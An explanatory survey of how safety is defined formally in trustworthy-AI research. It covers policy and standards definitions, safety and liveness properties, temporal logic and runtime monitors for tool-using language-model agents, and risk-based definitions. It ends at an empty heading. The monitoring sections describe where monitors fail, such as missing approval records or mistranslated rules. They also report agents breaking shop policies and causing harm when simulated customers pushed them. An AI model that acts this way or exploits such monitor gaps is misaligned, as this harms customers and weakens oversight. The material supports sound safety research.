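# Mathematical definitions and guarantees of safety in research on trustworthy AI

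## What does "safe" mean in the literature on trustworthy AI, and when is a definition of it formal?

Policymakers and researchers call an artificial intelligence system trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it. Trustworthiness includes privacy, fairness, transparency and human control as well as safety, which is roughly the absence of serious harm. All the main lists of what makes a system trustworthy include safety, and the bodies that write those lists define it in ordinary prose. Some researchers instead define it mathematically, so that someone can prove that a system is safe in the defined sense. These researchers come largely from formal methods (the branch of computer science that proves programs correct), control theory and statistics, and they bring different ideas about what needs to be proved.

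### Definitions in policy documents and standards

One of the most influential lists of requirements for trustworthy AI comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel appointed by the European Commission. Its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set out seven requirements, including "technical robustness and safety". Under this requirement, systems should "reliably behave as intended while minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm, and preventing unacceptable harm", as quoted by PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on the ethics and law of information technology. The group divided the requirement into four parts: resilience to attack, a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability with reproducibility. Safety in the ordinary sense therefore shares one of the four parts with fallback plans. The Commission lists no later edition of the guidelines. The only follow-up,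 in July 2020, was a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, also has seven entries, including "safe". NIST took its definition from a 2022 specification by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which says that an AI system should not, "under defined conditions", bring about "a state in which human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". A state that endangers people is a hazard, meaning that it can lead to harm under some surrounding conditions, so a system can fail this definition before anyone gets hurt. The 2023 text is still current in October 2026, though a revision is in progress. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White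 House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These deletions would not change the definition of safety.

The third definition is older, covers every kind of product, and comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, which instructs the people who draft technical standards. The first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase that still circulates. The third edition, published in 2014, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, so the new wording changes little. ISO/IEC put the 2014 edition under periodical review in October 2024 and has not replaced it. IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) supplements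 it with advice for settings where people, machines and their working context reduce risk together.

The same system can count as safe under Guide 51 but not under the definition that NIST borrowed. Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and assumes that every product carries some risk. A machine with a minute chance of killing its operator can therefore count as safe. On a strict reading of the NIST definition, it is not safe if the fatal state can occur at all under the defined conditions. Guide 51 also advises against using "safety" as an adjective, recommending "protective helmet" over "safety helmet", because buyers may take the latter as an assurance that no risk remains.

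All three definitions also leave terms unspecified, such as which harm is unacceptable or which conditions are the defined ones. Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on the formal side of the field, acknowledges that there is no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy or on who has the authority to decide. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop whose participants had no single definition of safety either. They were researchers whom the US National Science Foundation funds to work on safe learning systems, and invited colleagues from machine learning. Some meant that the system stays out of bad states (a drone does not hit the ceiling), some that it withstands an attacker, and some that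 the people around it can understand what it will do and why. They did agree that the harm a failure does depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

### What makes a treatment formal

A formal treatment of safety needs a mathematical model of the system, a specification that states precisely which behaviour is acceptable, and a method of showing, by steps that anyone can check, that the model meets the specification.

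A small invented case shows all three. A hospital has a program that advises nurses on the dose of a drug. The nurse enters the patient's weight *w* in kilograms, between 2 and 150, and the patient's kidney function *k* as a fraction of normal, between 0 and 1. The program computes a dose in milligrams:

*f*(*w*, *k*) = min(5*wk*, 400)

This formula is the model. The specification, φ, is that the dose never exceeds 400 mg or 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. The inference uses the fact that the smaller of two numbers is never larger than either of them, so *f* is at most 400 and at most 5*wk*. Since *k* is at most 1, 5*wk* is at most 5*w*, which is the limit per kilogram. The proof holds for every patient in the range, including those no tester would think to try.

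Real systems make each part harder. The model may be a neural network with millions of numerical parameters, in which case the inference needs specialised software. Alur and colleagues review the available methods and find a drawback in each. Testing and simulation are widely used but give no formal guarantee. Formal verification gives one, but it scales badly and often cannot handle properties that concern meaning, such as "the advice is not misleading", because these can seldom be written as a formula. Statistical methods suit systems that are inherently uncertain, and their result is a probability.

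None of the policy definitions is formal by this test, and they didn't need to be, because they were written for organisations and for committees that draft standards. The definition NIST uses comes closest. It refers to conditions and forbidden states, and would become formal once someone specified both, along with a model of how the system moves from state to state. Cano Córdoba similarly describes the expert group's requirements as a list of what a system needs, and formal methods as one popular way to provide it.

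### The form of a guarantee

Such an inference produces a guarantee, and guarantees share the form *if assumptions A hold, then system S satisfies specification φ*. Logicians write "*S* satisfies φ" as *S* ⊨ φ. For the dosing program, *A* includes the ranges of *w* and *k* and the assumption that the computer executes the formula as written.

The proof guarantees a safe dose only if *A* holds. For a child of 20 kg with 60% of normal kidney function, the right dose is 5 × 20 × 0.6 = 60 mg, and the limit is 100 mg. If the nurse types 60 for the kidney function instead of 0.6 and the program accepts it, the first term in the formula becomes 6,000, the cap of 400 applies, and the program recommends 400 mg, four times the limit. The proof is still correct, but one of its assumptions was false, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case. The chance that *A* fails therefore limits what anyone can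 conclude about the chance of harm.

Guarantees of this form also differ in strength, depending on how φ has to hold.

- *Always.* Every dose that the program can recommend under *A* is within the limit. One counterexample refutes the claim.
- *With probability at least 1 − δ.* Here δ is a small number that the analyst states. If δ is 0.001 for each dose and the hospital gives 10,000 doses a month, the guarantee is compatible with ten overdoses a month on average. If errors strike independently at that rate, a month without any is next to impossible.
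- *On average.* The expected excess over the limit is, say, no more than 1 mg per dose. That is true if every patient gets 1 mg too much, which may be harmless. It is equally true if one patient in 300 gets 300 mg too much and the rest get none.

The meaning of the middle form depends on what the probability ranges over. It may be the next dose or the sample of data from which the analyst calculated the bound. In the second case, δ is the chance of drawing an unlucky sample, which can make the bound wrong for every patient at once.

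### Reliability, verification and validation

NIST, again following the ISO/IEC specification, counts a system as reliable if it can do its job "without failure" over a stated period and in stated conditions. Reliability and safety can each occur without the other. A dosing program that computes its formula correctly for ten years is reliable, but it harms newborns if the formula is wrong for them. A program that crashes every other day is unreliable, but it may hurt nobody if it shows a blank screen and the nurses go back to the paper chart.

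The European guidelines do not clearly separate safety from reliability. Havrda and Rakova (2020), in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*, observe that the expert group ties a system's safety closely to its reliability, meaning that the system does what it should without harming living beings or the environment. These are two requirements, and evidence that a system does what it should is not evidence that it avoids harm.

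Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification is right for the job. NIST, using wording from another ISO standard, defines validation as confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements "for a specific intended use". Writers often conflate the two terms. For example, Cano Córdoba introduces "verification and validation" as the area where formal methods prove a model's behaviour correct, but a proof shows only that the model meets its specification.

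If we replace the dosing program's formula with *f* = 0, it always recommends no drug. The new program always satisfies φ, and the proof is even shorter, but it would leave every patient untreated. The fault is that φ has an upper limit but no lower one. Further proofs from φ would not reveal this, so someone who knows the drug has to read the specification and point it out.

### Where the system ends

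So far the analysis has treated the dosing aid as a function that takes two numbers and returns one. That choice sets a system boundary, which separates what an analysis includes from what it leaves out or assumes. The scales, the patient's record and the nurses who use the aid are all outside this boundary.

Suppose the same program is used on a busy ward at night, where the scales show pounds. The 20 kg child's weight reads as about 44, so the nurse types 44 and enters the kidney function correctly. The program recommends 5 × 44 × 0.6 = 132 mg, more than twice the right dose and above the child's true limit of 100 mg. This time every listed assumption about the inputs is true, because 44 lies between 2 and 150. The specification also holds, because 132 mg is below 5 × 44 = 220 mg. A runtime monitor (a program that checks a system's actions against a specification as it runs and can block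 them) would let the dose through, because it also receives the number 44 and cannot check the child's weight independently. Alur and colleagues name this lack of ground truth as the main limit of monitoring.

Patients on the same ward can be harmed in other ways. A colleague may have given the evening dose but not yet recorded it. Nurses may stop checking the aid's recommendations after a year of sensible ones. The hospital may decide that the aid makes it unnecessary to keep the pharmacist who used to review prescriptions, which changes the risk to patients even though the software stays the same.

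Socially situated safety is the protection of people from harm by a system in actual use, considered together with its users, the people it affects, and the organisations and institutions around it. To study it, an analyst has to widen the system boundary to include the scales, the night shift and the staffing decision.

The standards bodies mostly draw the system's boundary that widely already. NIST calls all seven of its characteristics attributes of a socio-technical system, meaning the technology together with the people and organisations around it. Guide 51 requires drafters to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. Entering a weight in pounds surely qualifies. The guide also ranks the remedies. Changing the design comes first, which here might mean connecting the scales to the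 program so that nobody types a weight. Guards come second, such as a check that rejects a weight far from the last one on record. Instructions, such as a label reading "kg only", come last because people do not always follow them.

Some authors also treat how safe people feel as part of safety. Havrda and Rakova suggest measuring whether people can go about their daily lives without fear or risk of injury, for instance near self-driving cars. Participants at the workshop noted that a system can meet the technical definitions and still seem unsafe to the people who deal with it. An unsafe system can also seem safe, which is probably more dangerous on a ward, where nurses can feel entirely comfortable with an aid that is overdosing children. Perceived safety is worth measuring, but measuring it does not replace counting the harm.

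Moving the boundary outwards makes safety harder to prove. The formula for the dose is exact, but nobody has an equally good equation for a tired nurse or a hospital's budget, so each addition requires either a rougher model or a new assumption.

Formal research on AI safety works with five families of definition, and they differ in what they model and in what they require of it:

- A system is safe if no trace, the sequence of states or actions that one run of it produces, ever breaks a stated rule.
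- A system is safe if the probability or the expected amount of harm stays below a stated bound.
- A neural network is safe if its outputs provably satisfy a stated condition for every input in a given set.
- A controlled system, such as a vehicle or a robot, is safe if its controller never lets it leave a chosen set of states.
- An AI system is safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings, if someone can prove from that description that the effects stay acceptable.

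## How is "nothing bad ever happens" written as mathematics, and can it be enforced on AI agents?

In 1977 Leslie Lamport divided the properties one may want to prove about a program into two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. He introduced the terms in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, a paper about programs that run at the same time and share data. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined both terms exactly in *Defining Liveness* (1985). Researchers who call an AI agent safe when none of its runs breaks a rule still use those definitions.

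### Safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of states that a single run of a system produces. Alpern and Schneider assume that every trace is infinite, so they treat a run that ends as repeating its last state forever. A property *P* is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if every trace it can produce is in *P*.

*P* is a safety property if every trace outside *P* has a finite beginning *u* such that no trace starting with *u* is in *P*. A violation therefore happens at a definite step, and no later step can repair it. One example is the rule that a shop's agent never pays out money before it has authenticated the customer. If the agent pays first, checking the customer's identity afterwards doesn't undo the violation.

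*P* is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence *u*, some trace in *P* starts with *u*. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is an example. However long a customer has waited, the answer may still come, so no finite log is enough to prove a violation.

These definitions differ from the everyday meaning of "safe". "The agent never recommends the same film twice" is a safety property, even though violating it hurts nobody. "The alarm eventually sounds if the patient stops breathing" is a liveness property, even though violating it can be fatal. Adding a deadline, as in "the alarm sounds within ten seconds", makes it a safety property, because after ten silent seconds nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

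Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, a property might require the agent to authenticate the customer eventually and to make no payment before doing so. The safety part is "no payment before authentication", and the liveness part is "the agent eventually authenticates the customer".

The general proof splits *P* into a safety property *S* and a liveness property *L*. Let *S* be the set of traces for which each finite beginning can continue into some trace in *P*. This is a safety property, because any trace outside *S* has a beginning that cannot continue into *P*, and every other trace with that beginning is also outside *S*. Let *L* be the set of all traces that are in *P* or outside *S*. This is a liveness property, because every finite sequence can continue into a trace in *L*. If the sequence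 can continue into a trace in *P*, that trace is also in *L*. If it cannot, all its continuations are outside *S* and therefore in *L*. A trace in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*.

The two parts usually need different proofs. To prove safety, it is enough to find a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad event. Proving liveness requires showing that the system makes progress. A system that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, just as the dosing program that always recommended zero satisfied its upper limit.

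### The rule in temporal logic

Most specifications of this kind use linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought to computer science in 1977. It adds operators for time to ordinary logic. **G** means "at every step", **F** means "now or at some later step", and **O** means "now or at some earlier step". The payment rule becomes

**G**(*pay* → **O** *authenticate*)

or, in words, "at every step, if the agent pays, then it has authenticated the customer by then". Consider two short traces:

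- Trace A: look up the order, authenticate, pay.
- Trace B: look up the order, pay, authenticate.

In trace A the agent pays only at step 3, after authentication at step 2, so the implication is true at step 3. It is also true at steps 1 and 2 because no payment happens there. Trace A therefore satisfies the rule. In trace B the agent pays at step 2, after only the look-up, so the implication is false at that step and the whole formula is false. The first two actions of trace B are the finite beginning *u* in the definition, and the authentication at step 3 does not undo the violation.

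A program can check this rule with very little memory. It starts in the state "not authenticated" and moves to "authenticated" when the agent authenticates the customer. If a payment arrives before then, the program moves to "violated" and stays there. Software can translate any formula of linear temporal logic over finite traces into this kind of machine, called a finite automaton, although the automaton for a long formula can be very large.

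Agent sessions end, so the definition over infinite traces needs a finite counterpart. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) defines a safety property for finite runs as one where every violating run has a beginning that no continuation can repair. The paper contrasts this with a rule that every trigger must eventually get a response. After a trigger without a response, the rule is false, but a later response would make it true, so the paper's system reports the duty as pending. If the session ends first, the system reports a failure, but by then there is no action left to block.

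### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered runtime monitors that follow a single run, cannot look ahead, and can intervene only by stopping the run. He concluded that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

Suppose the monitor stops a run after the actions *u*. Its decision depends only on *u*, so it would also stop every other run that begins with *u*. Every run that the monitor rejects therefore has a finite beginning whose continuations are all rejected too, which is the definition of a safety property. For "every customer eventually gets an answer", there is no right moment to stop the agent, and stopping it would only ensure that a waiting customer never gets one.

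A monitor that can only stop a program also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a requirement that an alarm sound within ten seconds. It can detect that ten seconds have passed without an alarm, but it cannot stop the clock, and stopping the program does not make the alarm sound. A monitor with more powers could sound the alarm itself. Engineers use a related device, called a shield, to correct the actions of controllers that learn by trial and error.

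### Requirements that no single run can violate

Some requirements depend on the set of all runs, or traces, that a system can produce, so they cannot be judged one run at a time. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider described them in *Hyperproperties* (2010). While a trace property is a set of acceptable traces, a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its traces is one of those sets.

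Mean response time is one of their examples. Suppose a service must answer within one second on average. One system has five possible runs, which take 3, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 seconds, so its mean is 1 second and it passes. Another system's runs take 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1 seconds, so its mean is 2 seconds and it fails. The three-second run occurs in both, so nobody can tell from that run alone whether the requirement holds.

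Another example is the leakage of secrets. If a stranger asks a shop's agent about an order number, the agent might reply "I cannot discuss that order" when the order exists and "there is no such order" when it does not. Each reply looks discreet on its own, but the difference between them lets the stranger work out which order numbers are real. To prevent this, two runs with the same public input and different secrets must give the same public output, and checking this requires comparing runs.

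The same reasoning applies to differences in how a system treats groups of people. Suppose a bank's assistant turns down 30% of applicants from one group and 10% from another. Each refusal, with its reasons, could equally have come from a bank that treats the groups alike, so a monitor that follows one application at a time has nothing to block. Somebody has to add up the outcomes of many applications and decide which rates to compare, since fairness criteria can conflict. This is a problem for protecting people in practice, because discrimination is among the harms the public worries about most.

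Formal methods can handle some claims about many runs, with limitations. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that computes the probability that a language model's continuation of a given text will be biased, by a measure the user supplies, such as a count of male and female terms. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for each candidate. At each step, the tool follows the most likely candidates until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9 or their number reaches a cap. It groups everything else into a single "rest" state. A model checker then calculates the exact probability of bias in the resulting tree.

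The answer is exact for the tree but much less exact for the model. With a threshold of 0.9 at each of ten steps, the tree may cover as little as 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of what the model could write, and less if the cap takes effect. Even if the tool reports zero probability of bias, the remaining 65% could contain biased text. The tree also grows quickly, with three candidates per step producing 59,049 texts of ten tokens. Each result applies to only one opening text.

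### From a rule to a check on tool calls

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, meaning functions for tasks such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that proofs before deployment are impractical for such models because their reasoning is opaque and their makers keep updating them. A monitor avoids this difficulty by checking only the model's outputs. For an agent, the natural outputs to check are the tool calls, since it changes records or moves money only through them. The trace is then the sequence of calls and their results.

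Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a monitor of this kind, Agent-C. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, each with a written policy. The shop's agent should "always first confirm the user ID by email or name+zip". In Agent-C's rule language this becomes a condition on the tool that fetches an order. Before any call to it, the agent must have looked up a user by e-mail address, the look-up must have found someone, and that person must own the order in question. The check then proceeds as follows:

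1. The model proposes a call, for example for the details of an order.
2. Agent-C fetches the facts that the rule refers to, such as the owner of the order, from the shop's records.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace so far, and translates the trace and the rule into a logical formula.
4. A solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for some continuation of the trace that satisfies the rule. If it finds one, the call goes ahead.
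5. If it finds none, Agent-C discards the call and the model has to produce another. After a fixed number of attempts, Agent-C records an error message instead.

Step 4 applies the definition of a safety property almost word for word, because a call fails the check if it would leave no continuation of the session that satisfies the rule. A stricter test that required every continuation to satisfy the rule would be useless, because almost any session could still break the rule later and the agent would never be allowed to act.

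Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complies with the rule and Agent-C allows a call, the trace extended by that call also complies. They assume that no other process changes the shop's records in the meantime, and a busy shop would have to ensure this. Their rule language can also express duties, such as "after opening a file, close it". The guarantee is weaker for duties, as Schneider's result suggests. Agent-C lets a session continue while the duty is pending, but it cannot make the model close the file. If the model tries to end the session first, Agent-C marks the ending as an error, and the theorem about whole sessions covers only those that end without an error.

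The tests used 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, with a language model playing the customer. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in 100% of runs. The table gives Kamath and colleagues' remaining results for three of the five models, as percentages.

| Model and setting | Kept the rules, no guardrail | Finished the task within the rules, no guardrail | Finished the task within the rules, Agent-C |
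|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

The last column shows that the strict monitor made the agents more useful, especially the one with the weaker model. Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the second attempt, in which the model often produces a call that complies. But the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the airline tasks is barely larger than the spread between trials. With Qwen3-32B, an older rule-based monitor, AgentSpec, did slightly better than Agent-C on those tasks (38.7% against 35.8%). Agent-C also took an average of 480 seconds per task with that model, against 333 without a guardrail.

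The 100% mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the theorem already implies that a correct implementation will keep the rules. Kamath and colleagues also report no harm in 17 further tasks per setting in which the simulated customer tried to get something forbidden, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guardrail caused harm in 29% of these tasks in the shop setting. But they count an outcome as harmful only if the agent broke the policy on the way, so an agent that never breaks the policy scores zero for harm by definition, whatever else happens to the customer.

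The remaining question is the quality of the rules, which Kamath and colleagues wrote by hand for these tests. The policy allows refunds to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but the printed formula accepts the original method or any method whose name contains "gift_card". The formula does not check that the card exists, although the refund tool may. Similarly, the rule treats a customer as authenticated once an e-mail address matches the order. The shop has to decide whether that is good enough evidence of identity, since no proof about the trace can settle it.

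Xiao and colleagues instead translate each rule into a finite automaton in advance, so that no solver has to run during the session. They also split each rule into an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. For example, the assumption may be that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and the guarantee that the agent refunds no more than the authorised amount. If either has permanently failed, their monitor blocks the agent and reports which one. This makes explicit some assumptions that usually go unstated, but only those that the monitor can check from the data it receives.

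### What the trace has to contain

A rule about approval is useful only if approvals appear in the trace. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running a monitor over recorded sessions from existing security benchmarks. Its five general rules require prior approval for risky actions: deleting things, removing protections, making payments, sending data and changing devices. The rules are written in a version of temporal logic that can also refer to particular objects and time limits.

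The monitor flagged 71.8% of 483 recorded attacks in one benchmark. In another, it flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 29.3% of the harmless sessions, though with only 123 harmless sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 22% and 38%. In the banking tasks, it flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless sessions, which would make it close to useless as an automatic block.

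The problem was the recordings in the second benchmark, not the logic. They contain no approvals, so the condition "someone approved this" was never true, and the rule flagged every risky action. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword list would have given the same verdicts. The monitor separated attacks from ordinary work better when they checked where a payee's details had come from, in sessions that recorded this.

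In 52.4% of the successful attacks in the second benchmark, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, which is still soon enough if the monitor can block the call. All these figures come from replayed recordings, so they do not show how an agent would have behaved after a block.

An organisation that wants to enforce "no deletion without approval" therefore has to change both its software and how people give approval. If a manager approves a deletion in conversation, the monitor has no record of it and will block a legitimate action. Staff may then start approving everything in advance, in which case the rule would hold in every trace without protecting anyone.

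### From English to formula

People state requirements in ordinary language, and few of them can write temporal logic. The obvious remedy is to have a language model do the translation. The danger is a formula that is well formed but has the wrong meaning. Take this attempt at the payment rule:

**G**(*pay* → **F** *authenticate*)

This formula differs from the correct version by one letter, and means that whenever the agent pays, it authenticates the customer at that moment or later. Trace B, in which a stranger gets the money, satisfies the formula, while Trace A, in which the agent did everything right, violates it. Even a monitor that enforced the formula perfectly would therefore allow the fraud and block the legitimate payment.

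In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies, published from 2022 to 2026, on how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. They regard translation as the field's bottleneck. Their main evidence comes from Planetarium, a benchmark for translation into a planning language, which describes a starting situation and a goal so that a planning program can find the steps between them. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, produced well-formed output in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was right in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

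Those figures are probably too pessimistic for safety rules today. They concern whole planning problems, which have many more details than a rule like "authenticate first", and the field has advanced since GPT-4o. In the review, a tool published in 2023 produced correct temporal logic translations in 44.4% to 86.1% of cases, depending on how it handled ambiguous wording. Even at the upper figure, about one rule in seven would be wrong, and the review found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

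Other evidence suggests that translation can work well when the vocabulary is small and every tool has a name. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for the shop from the English policy. An agent under those rules scored exactly the same as under the hand-written ones, with 100% compliance and 42.1% of tasks completed. The machine-written rules differed from the human ones and tended to include superfluous checks. The test used one short, clear policy and one model as the agent.

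Ferrando argues that nobody should accept a machine-written specification without formal validation. Such validation can catch a rule that contradicts itself or another rule, but not a consistent but wrong rule, because the only standard of comparison is what the policy's writers meant. Dantas and colleagues similarly note that a new domain has no independently correct translation to check against. Perhaps the most practical test is to show people short traces such as A and B and ask which ones they would accept.

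### Safe actions and safe tasks

Even a correct rule applies only to individual actions, while the customer and the shop care about the whole task. Dantas and colleagues consider one study on this point the most consequential in their collection. They report that a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they reached unsafe outcomes by other routes.

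The 94.1% figure comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,970 sessions on τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. It applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. The checker was the same language model with a different prompt, so it provided no formal guarantee. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last action through, though this happened in only 28 sessions.

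The results also do not show that blocking made things worse. Without a checker, the models completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely and correctly, depending on the model and the setting. With a checker that had the written policy, they completed between 0% and 4.7%. The models never completed more than 28.7% of the tasks, safely or unsafely. The original figures do not support the statement "Enforcement reduces SSR", which Dantas and colleagues list among the field's main claims, where SSR is the share of tasks completed safely and correctly.

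Sah and colleagues report that catching a violation rarely led to a safe solution. In nearly 85% of interventions, the model failed to find an acceptable alternative. The setups with a checker also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as the model alone, and this extra processing is the "tax" in the paper's title.

The checkers and a separate audit almost certainly counted violations differently, so the 94% must refer to a narrower set of violations than the 5% does. The checkers intervened about 2,400 times in the whole study. If those interventions were 94% of all violations, the checkers would have missed only about 150. But the audit found violations in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's 1,035 sessions on the shop tasks, so more than 600 sessions with an active checker contained violations.

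Agent-C's results on the same benchmark are very different. Under Agent-C, even the small model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of the shop tasks within the rules. Part of the gap must come from how each team defined a violation, because Qwen3-8B completed 11.3% within the rules with no guardrail, while GPT-OSS-20B completed none under the stricter audit of Sah and colleagues. Agent-C's method of steering the model to a permitted call may also contribute. Neither team tested the other's checker, so the size of each effect is unknown.

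Dantas and colleagues graded the field's nine main empirical claims with GRADE, a scheme from medicine for rating confidence in a body of evidence. Seven received the lowest grade, "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. These include the translation figures, the result on blocked actions and the claim that monitors achieve 100% compliance in closed settings. The other two claims, rated "Moderate", are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a broad safety benchmark and that language models write well-formed temporal logic more than 90% of the time.

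The review reports weaknesses of its own. One person selected the studies, and when three co-authors later repeated the search, they agreed that the review had missed 11 relevant papers and included three that did not fit its criteria. The grades may also be generous, since each claim started at "High" where the usual rules for observational studies start at "Low". A low grade affects any estimate of how often an agent under a monitor like Agent-C will complete a real customer's task without harm, but it does not affect the monitor's theorem, which anyone can check line by line.

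## How is safety expressed as risk, and what can data guarantee about it?

A rule on traces only separates runs that break it from those that do not. Systems that learn from data make mistakes at some rate, and some mistakes matter far more than others. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers therefore ask how often a system causes harm, how bad the harm is, and how certain the answers are.

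### Risk and epistemic uncertainty

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. The definition comes from the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who had looked for what engineers in different fields mean by safety. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies it to robots, vehicles and systems that support decisions about people.

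An unwanted outcome counts as harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm, which is the average severity weighted by probability. Calculating it requires knowing the probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty arises when they are unknown or only partly known, but more evidence could in principle supply them.

Suppose two hospitals each test a different dosing program and find one overdose per 1,000 doses, but the first tested a million doses and the second tested a thousand. Guide 51 defines risk using only probability and severity, so the two programs have the same estimated risk. Under Varshney's definition, the second program is less safe because its hospital knows less about it.

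Some decision theorists object that probability can express all uncertainty. They would describe the second hospital's ignorance as a wider spread of probability over the possible error rates. This works well for the two hospitals, but less well for a kind of harm that nobody has thought of, because nobody can assign it a probability. Varshney keeps the distinction because harm often occurs in rare or unexpected conditions.

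The definition is not yet formal because it gives no measure of epistemic uncertainty and does not say how much extra risk is worth accepting to reduce that uncertainty. The threshold also applies to single outcomes, so harm that is slight for each person but large in total seems to fall outside it. For example, Varshney lists a web portal that picks the top news story as an application where safety is not critical, but millions of people may see a bad pick, even if it hurts none of them much.

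### Why a low average error is not enough

Machine learning already minimises a quantity called risk. A model *h* takes features *X*, such as weight and kidney function, and predicts a label *Y*, such as the right dose. A loss function *L* measures the error, and the risk is the expected loss:

*R*(*h*) = E[*L*(*h*(*X*), *Y*)]

Developers do not know the true distribution of patients, so they average over *m* training examples instead:

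*R*ₑₘₚ(*h*) = (1/*m*) Σ *L*(*h*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

They then choose the model with the smallest average, a method called empirical risk minimisation. If the examples are independent draws from the true distribution and the class of models is not too complex, the average approaches the true risk as *m* grows.

Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that this method reduces the probability of harm, but argue that it does not ensure safety. Suppose the hospital replaces its dosing formula with a model trained on past prescriptions. Those prescriptions may come from a different mix of patients than the ward now treats. Even if the mix matches, the data may include almost no newborns with kidney failure. With so few examples, the model's output for these patients depends on assumptions built into the type of model.

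The theory also concerns averages over many cases. If a small clinic uses the model on only 20 patients, the harm to them can be far worse than the average. And the loss may not measure harm. Squared error treats 10 mg too much and 10 mg too little as equally bad, even if only the overdose is dangerous. Varshney adds that the right loss can depend on whose perspective we take. A loan applicant wants approval, the lender wants repayment, and society wants fair treatment of different groups.

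Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend four strategies from engineering:

- *Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it, as when an airship's builders avoid hydrogen. In machine learning, they suggest models that people can interpret, and leaving out features that do not cause the outcome.
- *Safety reserves* allow for more strain than the designer expects. The counterpart is to choose a model that does tolerably well under the worst plausible distribution.
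- *Safe fail* means that a system stays safe when it stops working, like an electrical fuse. A model can decline to predict and pass the case to a person.
- *Procedural safeguards* lie outside the system's core function and include audits, training and warnings.

The third strategy can miss doubtful cases where there were few training examples. Models usually decline cases close to the boundary between two answers, assuming these are the doubtful ones. But with few examples, the boundary's position is close to a guess, so a case far from it can be just as doubtful. Varshney and Alemzadeh would therefore send every case with a rare combination of features to a person.

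Both papers also treat fairness as a safety reserve, but their formulas need correcting. Varshney's paper requires the protected group's risk divided by everyone else's to be at least 4/5, which puts no upper limit on the protected group's risk. The joint paper changes this to at most 5/4, but its formula, as printed, compares the total harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. If the protected group is 10% of the population, each member could bear up to 11.25 times as much risk as other people, because 0.1 × 11.25 equals 0.9 × 1.25. Comparing the average harm per person fixes this.

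### Expected harm and the worst cases

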